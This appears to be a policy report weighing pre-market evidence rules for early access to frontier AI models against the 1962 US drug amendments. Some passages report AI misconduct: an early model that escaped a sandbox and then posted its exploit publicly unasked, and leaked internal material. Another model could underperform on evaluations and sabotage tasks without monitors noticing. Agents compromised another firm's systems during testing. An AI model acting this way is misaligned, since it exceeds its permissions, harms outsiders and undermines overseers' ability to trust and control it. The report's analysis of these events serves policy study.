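# Pre-market evidence requirements for early access to frontier AI models

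## What is early access to a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer questions about biology, summarize contracts and operate a computer, though laws differ in which models they cover. Early access is the use of such a model by a limited, chosen group before it is open to the public. In 2026 two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, let selected organizations use their most capable models first, largely because those models had become very good at breaking into computer systems. The companies chose the organizations, set the terms and decided when to let more people in. A law could instead make access depend on evidence. The United States has regulated medicines this way since 1962, when Congress responded to thalidomide, a sedative that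 caused severe birth defects, by requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug works before they sell it.

### Hosted models, open weights and safeguards

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A developer can keep that file on servers under its control and let customers send requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Or it can publish the file. Anyone who downloads these open weights can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it to remove its refusals, and pass copies on. The developer cannot withdraw the file afterwards.

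A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer, even though by its own account this meant recalling a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

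Hosting also lets the developer add safeguards, which are measures in or around a model that block harmful use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs separate programs called classifiers alongside it to scan for signs of misuse, and searches past traffic for abuse that got through.

A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects that people will eventually find universal ones too. Its strategy is to catch them quickly and make them hard to develop. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests,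 GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of safeguards have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse.

One model can also become different products depending on its safeguards. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to a less capable model, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later pair that follows the same pattern. A law on "releasing a model" would therefore have to specify whether it means the weights alone or the weights with a particular set of safeguards, because evidence that Fable is safe for the public is mostly evidence about its safeguards.

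### The usual order of access

Access tends to widen in the order below. Developers merge or skip stages, and many models never reach the last one.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its automated systems | All access, at once |
| Government testers | Public testing bodies, often alongside private evaluators | All access; the developer can also change or cancel the release |
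| Selected partners | Organizations that the developer has picked | Access, partner by partner |
| Limited preview | Applicants who pass a check | Access, account by account; the developer can tighten safeguards |
| Wide release | The general public or any paying customer | Access for everyone, at a high cost to customers |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Nothing |

The right-hand column covers only access. What a model has already done cannot be undone, even at the first stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that preceded Mythos 5, gives an example. The model's rapid progress in training worried the company, so it kept an early version from general staff use for 24 hours while a small group ran roughly a dozen quick assessments. The group found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and on 24 February 2026 Anthropic opened the model to its staff.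 The most worrying behavior appeared only after that. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. It did, and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several public websites. Another early version put internal technical material on a public page against an employee's wishes. Anthropic could retrain the model but could hardly be certain that nobody had read the pages. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

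Government testers get access to models before launch, and some continue testing afterward. The two most relevant to this report are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's public release, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any single launch.

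The partner and preview stages have grown into standing programs with tiers. In OpenAI's Daybreak program, the Blue tier gives approved defenders the general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and the Red tier gives them models specially trained in cybersecurity. Anthropic's counterpart, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

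On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public entirely. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic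 promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic monitored partners' requests for misuse but states that it did not block requests when a classifier flagged them, because defenders need some of the same functions that attackers do.

The stated reason was the model's skill at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic had used it to find thousands, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Outside testers reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. They also reported that it could not finish a simulation of an industrial control environment and found no new way out of a properly configured,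 up-to-date sandbox.

A footnote in the system card matters more for the legal question than any of these results. According to the footnote, Anthropic's written policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic chose to withhold it, and different management could have released it without breaking the company's own rules.

Anthropic had just as much discretion over lifting the restriction. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reported that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements. It also stated that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company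 launched Fable 5 one week later. The safeguards may well have been good by then, since Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic itself decided that they were good enough.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, did apply. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in actual use and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at this level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit writing, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8,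 a JavaScript engine. During that test Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws.

The Critical level called for stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen them, then concluded that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. On 3 September, it gave the model to a limited set of organizations and, according to 9to5Mac, promised access to all paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". By the following week, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model was available in the API and two of the company's work products. This general version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, which OpenAI reserved at first for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that the company declined to name the first organizations and said it would widen access only once it was confident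 of "the right calibration", a condition that is hard for an outsider to check.

The short limited phase was partly for safety, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity for a very large model. A staged release does not by itself show that the developer is using the interval to gather safety evidence.

OpenAI published some unfavourable evidence about Astra. It found that when its researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Whether that improvement outweighs the ability to evade monitoring is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement using evidence it had produced itself.

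### What a pre-market evidence requirement would change

A pre-market evidence requirement is a legal rule that forbids distribution until the developer has supplied evidence of a set standard. It has three parts:

- Distribution is unlawful by default, so a developer that does nothing has no right to sell.
- The developer carries the burden of proof. Nobody else has to show that the product is dangerous.
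- Someone other than the developer decides whether the evidence meets a standard that the law has stated in advance.

OpenAI's framework resembles the first two parts, since a Critical model needs better safeguards before release and OpenAI's own staff have to show that it has them. It lacks the third part, an outside decision-maker. The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had an outside decision-maker but largely lacked the other two parts. The government intervened after Anthropic had lawfully released both models, and by Anthropic's account the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic objected to the procedure, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear technical grounds.

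Testing by a government body does not meet the definition either. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) pointed out in May that CAISI works under voluntary agreements with developers, and argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was writing about plans for an executive order on AI (the White House issued one in June), and compared the situation with that of drug companies, which must run clinical trials under a public agency's rules.

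### Two gates

A pre-market evidence requirement could apply before early access, before wide release, or before both. Mythos Preview reached only early access, while Astra reached early access and wide release within days.

There are good reasons to ask for less at the first gate. About 50 known organizations had Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic could have cut off any one of them. Early use is also where much of the evidence comes from: Anthropic's 24-hour check missed the behavior that monitored use later brought out, and a law that demanded complete proof before any use would close off a main source of that proof. Drug law has an answer to this problem in the investigational exemption, the permission under which researchers may give people an unapproved drug in order to study it. Delay has a cost as well. Anthropic reports that by early June its partners had found more than 10,000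 serious flaws, and it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Every week at the first gate would come out of the defenders' head start. (The count is Anthropic's own, and the company concedes that verifying and patching flaws is now slower than finding them.)

But early users get the more dangerous product. Mythos Preview's partners used the model without the blocks that Anthropic planned for general release, so safety depended on who the partners were and how well they protected their accounts. Evidence for early access should therefore cover the choice of partners, their security, the monitoring of their use and the model's own behavior. For general release, the main issue is whether the safeguards hold when millions of strangers can attack them repeatedly. A developer could have strong evidence for one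 stage and very little for the other.

Neither gate covers what happens inside the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents compromised the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, during an internal cyber evaluation. No customer was using the agents, so a rule about distribution would not have applied.

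## What did the 1962 US drug law require, and what did it achieve?

In 1938, American law first required drug companies to supply evidence before selling a new drug. The year before, more than a hundred people had died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company had to file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that its drug was safe for the uses on its label. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

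The application then took effect by itself unless the FDA objected in time. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, described the routine in an oral history for the FDA. Reviewers had sixty days from receipt. If they had no objection, or simply forgot the date, the company could start selling. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, and Kelsey understood that a drug had once got through because nobody acted. This arrangement is clearance by default: a product may go ahead when a review period ends without an objection. (The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, gives the limit as 180 days, which was the longest postponement the Act allowed.)

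Clearance by default helps applicants most when the reviewer is short of staff, as the FDA was. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's history. When Kelsey arrived in August 1960, about a dozen medical officers reviewed applications, several of them half-time. An officer who needed more time could declare an application incomplete, but had to list the deficiencies. The review period restarted when the company answered them and resubmitted. Kelsey used this procedure to keep thalidomide off the market for more than a year.

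### Thalidomide in the United States

The Cincinnati company Merrell had licensed thalidomide from the German firm Grünenthal, and in September 1960 it applied to sell the drug in the US as a sedative. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, West Germans were taking a million doses a day that year, and the US had no formal requirements for the data in a drug application. Kelsey had been at the agency for about a month. Her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

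All three reviewers found faults in Merrell's application. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in its translations. The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so their survival on huge doses was weak evidence that the drug was safe for people. Kelsey judged that most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. In early 1961, she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful and possibly irreversible tingling in the arms and feet, after taking the drug for a long time. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might damage a fetus, and the FDA asked Merrell for evidence about pregnancy. Merrell had only a study of use in late pregnancy, and it offered to put a warning on the label.

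Kelsey objected that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe. The 1938 Act already required companies to show safety, so an alert reviewer could keep a dangerous drug off the market under the old law. Kelsey did not foresee missing limbs, and she admits that the news from Germany surprised her. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts that Grünenthal told Merrell on 29 November 1961 that it was withdrawing the drug in Germany, and that Merrell telephoned the FDA the next day. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, and the FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative.

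Americans took thalidomide without FDA approval because the 1938 Act let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for investigation, with little supervision. Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. The FDA did not know this at the time, and the list of investigators Merrell had given Kelsey had only thirty or forty names. In the summer of 1962, Time's *Medicine* reported that Merrell had raised its count of the doctors it had supplied from about 100 to 1,231.

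Most of these doctors were not doing research. The FDA later obtained Merrell's instructions to its sales representatives, which led Kelsey to conclude that the "investigation" was largely a way to familiarize doctors with a product about to go on sale. Merrell's people told doctors that approval was close and that they did not need to worry much about keeping records. Many patients did not know they were taking an unapproved drug.

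The FDA found 17 American births with injuries linked to thalidomide, and its anniversary text, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, repeats that total. In an interview, Kelsey traces ten to tablets released for trials and seven or more to mothers who had got the drug overseas, though elsewhere in the interview she puts the overseas share at about half. Accounts that attribute all 17 to Merrell's trials are therefore wrong. The true number is probably higher, because doctors kept poor records and nobody could count the miscarriages and stillbirths. Still, estimates for the rest of the world exceed 10,000 children.

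Untracked distribution also made the danger harder to detect and the drug slower to recall. A German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected the drug and wrote to American medical centers to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so the absence of cases elsewhere seemed to show that the drug was not the cause. In December 1961 Merrell sent its first warning letter to only some of the investigators, and the FDA assumed that nobody else had the tablets. The FDA asked for the full list in April 1962. Inspectors then had to visit more than a thousand doctors, and Merrell did not report its recall complete until 20 July 1962, more than seven months after the German withdrawal.

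The FDA's approval requirement prevented the wide release of Merrell's tablets, and the injuries they caused all came through limited distribution. A policy that copied only this final approval requirement would leave out the part of drug law that addresses how American patients were harmed.

### A bill about prices

The effectiveness rule has a different origin, in hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened in 1959 in his Antitrust and Monopoly Subcommittee. The complaint, as Peltzman summarizes it, was that a company could patent a minor variant of an existing drug, because its chemical formula was new, and charge a high price for it. Heavy promotion would then persuade doctors that the variant was better. Doctors were said to be too easily convinced, because they had learned little about new compounds in their training and did not pay for the drugs themselves.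 A former medical director of a drug company told the subcommittee that the industry's trouble was that "they market so many of their failures".

Kefauver concluded that it would be cheaper for the government to check the claims in advance than for patients to find out afterwards. His bill, which also contained price controls, had met years of opposition. Peltzman doubts that it would have passed without thalidomide. Kelsey remembers that the fight "suddenly melted away" after the reporter Morton Mintz published her story in the Washington Post in July 1962. Congress dropped the price controls, kept the rule on effectiveness, added provisions on investigational drugs, and passed the law unanimously in October.

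An effectiveness rule would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which did make people sleep. If the 1962 law is used as a precedent for AI, thalidomide therefore supports demanding safety evidence and control over early distribution. Demanding that a product do what its seller claims requires Kefauver's argument that buyers cannot judge the product and sellers profit from that.

### What the amendments required

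The U.S. Congress passed the law as the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, usually known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. This section covers its provisions in the order a drug company encounters them.

Before testing a drug on people, a company needs an investigational exemption from the ban on distributing unapproved drugs. The 1962 law let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who acted through the FDA, attach three conditions to it:

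- The company first reports its preclinical tests, including tests on animals, and these must be adequate to justify the proposed trial.
- Each investigator signs an agreement to supervise the patients personally, or through people who answer to him, and not to pass the drug to anyone else.
- The company keeps records and reports data from the trial, so that the FDA can judge the drug later.

The second condition would have ruled out much of what Merrell did. Congress only authorized these conditions, and the FDA put them into force with regulations in 1963. According to Kelsey, the regulations also required companies to file their trial plans, name the investigators and their qualifications, describe the patients, report at least once a year, and tell the FDA immediately about any alarming side effect. The agency could stop a trial or order changes at any point.

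The consent requirement was a late addition by Senator Jacob Javits of New York, who asked whether people knew they were receiving investigational drugs. The law obliged the Secretary to require investigators to certify that they would tell patients the drug was investigational and obtain their consent. But it excused investigators where they thought this "not feasible" or, in their professional judgment, against the patient's interests, so a doctor could still decide alone not to tell a patient. Kelsey recalls the amendment as a flat requirement, which is stronger than what Congress wrote.

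The law also barred companies from shipping a new drug across state lines without an approval in effect. The Secretary had 180 days, or longer if both sides agreed, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. Congress kept a time limit but changed what happened when the FDA missed it, so that the drug now stayed off the market. Peltzman describes this change, less exactly, as the removal of the time limit. A company that lost its hearing could appeal to a federal court of appeals.

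The law lists six grounds on which the Secretary must refuse to approve a drug. On safety, he must refuse if the company has not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", if the results show the drug to be unsafe, or if they fail to show that it is safe. He must also refuse if the manufacturing controls are inadequate or the label is misleading.

The new ground for refusing a drug was a lack of substantial evidence that it would have its claimed effect. The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations, by experts qualified by scientific training" and experience. Such experts must be able to fairly conclude from these investigations that the drug will do what its label claims when used as directed. A well-controlled investigation compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, or with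 another baseline, to separate the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. Merrell's thirty testimonials would not have counted as evidence under this standard.

Under this narrow standard, the company chooses the claim and the FDA judges whether the evidence supports it. Congress did not require a drug to be better than existing ones or worth its price, so a variant that works no better than the old drug can still pass. The law therefore did little to address Kefauver's original complaint about costly minor variants. The definition also does not specify how many trials a company needs or how large the effect must be, though the FDA has filled in much of that detail since 1962. The scheme depends on a label with a limited set of uses, which general-purpose AI models do not have.

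Once a drug was on sale, the company had to keep records of clinical experience with it and report to the FDA as the agency prescribed. The FDA could withdraw an approval, after a hearing, if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe or if it turned out to lack substantial evidence of effectiveness. If a drug posed an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary could suspend sales at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but he could not delegate this power. Kelsey had found withdrawal under the old law "quite a tedious procedure", which was one reason she wanted every problem settled before approval.

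These provisions set different tests for trying a drug in people and for selling it. Before human testing, the company had to show that its laboratory and animal work justified exposing some people to the drug under supervision. Before sale, it had to show that the drug was safe and effective for its stated use, mostly with evidence from the human testing already permitted.

### Drugs already on sale

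Thousands of drugs had reached the market since 1938 with no evidence of effectiveness. Congress treated their old clearances as approvals and, in section 107 of the amendments, temporarily exempted the drugs from the effectiveness rule as long as their labels kept to the same uses. After a two-year grace period, the FDA could withdraw an old approval for lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness. The FDA asked panels from the National Academy of Sciences to help it judge the drugs, and manufacturers went to court.

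In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware confirmed that the power to withdraw approvals covered those granted before 1962. The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled against a company that sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a substance found in fruit. The company had given the FDA no controlled studies and argued instead that an exemption for certain drugs already on the market protected its products.

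According to an FDA history, thousands of prescription products either left the market or changed their labels in the years after 1962 because they lacked evidence of safety or effectiveness. This is the clearest benefit on record, but the number is hard to interpret because the FDA is reporting on its own work and counts useless drugs that disappeared together with useful drugs that lost a single claim from their labels. The review does show that companies had for years sold many products to doctors who believed in them without evidence that would satisfy a qualified expert.

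### Control of trials in practice

The new rules on investigations took longer to work. Kelsey became head of the FDA branch that handled investigations, which had twelve or thirteen physicians. The branch began with two or three hundred investigational filings, and by the mid-1970s it was receiving between 600 and 900 new ones each year. In the mid-1960s companies distributed another drug, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), widely and with poor control, and the FDA again learned who had received it only afterwards. The law had made such distribution much easier to punish, but the FDA still had to discover it first.

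Filed reports were also unreliable. When Kelsey's staff visited investigators, they found serious discrepancies between the investigators' records and what the companies had submitted, and in some cases doctors had falsified data. The FDA began to disqualify such doctors from receiving investigational drugs. This work lapsed for a while after a reorganization in the mid-1960s left no division responsible for it. In 1967 the agency set up a separate unit to visit sponsors, investigators and the committees that reviewed trials in institutions. An evidence requirement needs people to check the evidence at its source, and the FDA took about five years to organize them.

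### The fall in new drugs

In the best-known criticism of the law, Peltzman counted new chemical entities (drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before) and found that annual introductions fell by more than 60 percent after 1962. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the law's effect. Peltzman therefore estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law.

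He assumed that companies want a stock of drug formulas that grows with the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. This gives the equation

$$n_t = a + bX_{t-2} + cP_{t-2} - kN_{t-1}$$

$n_t$ is the number of new chemical entities in year $t$. $X$ is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions sold outside hospitals, and $P$ is the logarithm of spending on physicians' services, adjusted for price. Both are three-year averages centered two years earlier, because a drug then took about two years to develop. $N_{t-1}$ is the number of new entities already introduced, counted from 1945, and $k$ is the fraction of the gap that companies close in a year. Peltzman estimated the coefficients from data for 1948 to 1962 and got a $k$ of about 0.67. The equation reproduced both earlier cycles in drug introductions, including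 almost all of the drop after 1959. Using market data for the years after 1962, it predicted an average of 41 new entities a year, and the actual figure was about 25 lower. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

His main figures are these:

| Measure | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities per year | 41.5 (1951–62) | 16.1 (1963–70) |
| Other new drugs per year, mostly combinations of old ones | 297.9 (1951–62) | 94.4 (1963–70) |
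| US new chemical entities for each one in Britain | 1.13 (1960–61) | 0.52 (1966–71) |
| Share of all prescriptions won by important new entities a year after launch | 1.58% (1960–62) | 0.57% (1964–69) |
| The same share with diuretics and oral contraceptives included | 1.77% | 1.18% |

Fifteen annual observations are a small sample for estimating four coefficients and making an eight-year projection. The equation also has no term for scientific opportunity. If chemists had already found most of the drugs that the methods of the time could find, introductions would have fallen without any new law, and Peltzman's method would still have attributed the decline to the law. Thalidomide itself may also have made companies and doctors more cautious. That change would have coincided almost exactly with the amendments, so no American time series can separate the two effects.

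The comparison with Britain helps with the first problem, since British and American companies had access to the same science. American introductions fell by more than half relative to British ones. Peltzman thinks this understates the law's effect, because most new British drugs came from companies with large American sales, and some of those companies would have dropped drugs they could not also sell in the United States. Still, the comparison rests on only two ratios from two short periods. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise concluded that regulation was a major factor in rising costs and risks, and they found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms.

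Critics of the FDA sometimes cite more dramatic numbers. One article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that new drugs fell from 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70 and after. The earlier period includes the 1959 peak but not the slump of 1961 and 1962. The same article reports that developing a drug cost $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and that development times had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. The trial requirements surely contributed to both increases, but so did general price inflation and more ambitious medicine.

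The amendments probably cut the number of new drugs substantially, but Peltzman's exact figure and his claim that nothing else contributed are much less certain.

### What the missing drugs were worth

Congress meant to stop the sale of drugs that did not work, so a fall in the number of new drugs could be a good result. The law would have been a success if it had kept 25 worthless drugs a year off the market. Introductions of combination drugs and duplicates, which Kefauver had complained about most, fell even faster than those of new chemical entities.

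Peltzman compared the waste that the law prevented with the value of the drugs that were lost. If sellers before 1962 had exaggerated, he reasoned, doctors would have prescribed a new drug heavily at first and then cut back as they learned how little it did. Demand after launch should therefore have fallen more for drugs launched before the law than for drugs that had passed the new review, and the difference would measure the waste prevented. He measured the loss as the consumer surplus of the missing drugs, which is the value buyers would have got from them beyond what they paid. He estimated that the losses were far larger than the savings, with a net effect equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account of his wider work, puts the net cost at $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

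When Peltzman had to choose between assumptions, he tried to choose those that favored the law. For example, he assumed that doctors knew the true value of every FDA-approved drug from the day it went on sale. He also reports that he reached the same conclusion when he used experts' ratings of the drugs instead of market demand. Two years later, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* in the same journal.

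Peltzman's weakest assumption is that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. A patient who gets better may have recovered because of the drug, the attention, or the natural course of the illness. A doctor who sees a few dozen such patients cannot easily tell which, which is why researchers run controlled trials. If doctors confidently kept prescribing a useless drug, Peltzman's method would count that drug as valuable and the absence of drugs like it after 1962 as a loss. The review of older drugs suggests that doctors did this fairly often.

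Peltzman's sales data can also be read in two ways. He looked separately at important new drugs, those that won at least 1 percent of prescriptions in their part of the market. Their combined share of prescriptions fell by nearly two thirds, roughly as much as the number of new drugs, so the law does not seem to have kept out only minor ones. But that figure excludes diuretics and oral contraceptives, two categories that were almost new in 1960. With them included, the share fell by only a third. Peltzman attributes those drugs to research done before the amendments. He may be right, but the size of the loss depends heavily on that judgment. Prescriptions are also a poor measure of medical value, since a drug for a rare fatal disease sells very little.

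The 1973 article also doesn't count injuries prevented by better trials or stricter review as a benefit of the law, although Peltzman took up safety in his larger study. This benefit is hard to estimate because disasters are rare. Another drug as harmful as thalidomide on the American market could have outweighed years of lost innovation, and statistics from the 1960s can't establish how likely that was. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily.

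Delays in approval can do harm. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent reassessment, estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the wider economy. It also points out that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control. The vaccine case supports faster review when the need is urgent, but it is weaker evidence against review itself, because the vaccines went through large controlled trials first.

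### Deadlines and safety

Complaints about slow reviews eventually led Congress to put the FDA under new time pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of review, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. By 2008, its target was to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months.

That year, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the corrected figures for 1993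 to 2005 were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

Those percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few warnings can change the ratio substantially. The correction lowered it from nearly five to three. Approval timing also wasn't random. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs with the most worrying data, and those drugs would then cause more trouble later even without deadline pressure. The study supports a link between last-minute approval and later safety problems, but it doesn't show how much of that link the deadline caused.

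Later data show a similar pattern: among 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, those approved near a deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, after adjustment for other differences. Some of these drugs are also in Carpenter's data, so the two results are not fully independent. But medicines reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so fast review was not dangerous in itself, perhaps because quick decisions tend to be easy ones. About a third of the 222 had some safety event after approval, which is a good reason to keep the 1962 law's reporting duties and withdrawal powers alongside any test before sale.

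All the drugs in these comparisons had passed the FDA's review, so the results cannot show how a market without approval would have performed. They are relevant to how a legislature should set a review period. The 1962 amendments ended automatic clearance, but a reviewer who has committed to a deadline may still feel pressure to approve a drug before the evidence is sufficient.

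## Who decides on early access in the United States now?

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided who got a new model first. Government testers often saw it before launch, but they could not block its release. Since then, officials have intervened in two releases. They made Anthropic restrict a model that was already on sale, and they got OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group, though it had planned to release it to everyone. Neither intervention was based on a law about AI releases. Ten days before the first intervention, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any power to license AI models.

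### Voluntary tests and the comparison with drugs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

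Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then find out what the model itself can do, which helps them judge how bad a safeguard failure would be. These tests can't show how likely such a failure is, so they are better evidence about the model than about the product the public will get.

The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went much further, describing what is, taken literally, a pre-market evidence requirement. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that he said the White House was considering a process that would release risky models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

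The president was less sure. Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that he postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that the policy could weaken America's lead in AI, then signed a similar order less than two weeks later. The main change was a shorter government review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, puts the maximum at 90 days in the May draft and 30 in the signed version. Some people in the industry had wanted 14.

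### The order of 2 June

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The process has four steps:

- The agencies develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability and a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
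- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

A developer may decline to take part. The 30 days come before early access, although several summaries describe them as a period before public release. The order does not govern the later move from trusted partners to the public.

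The benchmarks identify models dangerous enough to deserve attention, but they do not establish what evidence a developer would need to show that such a model is safe enough to release. They cover only cybersecurity, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process.

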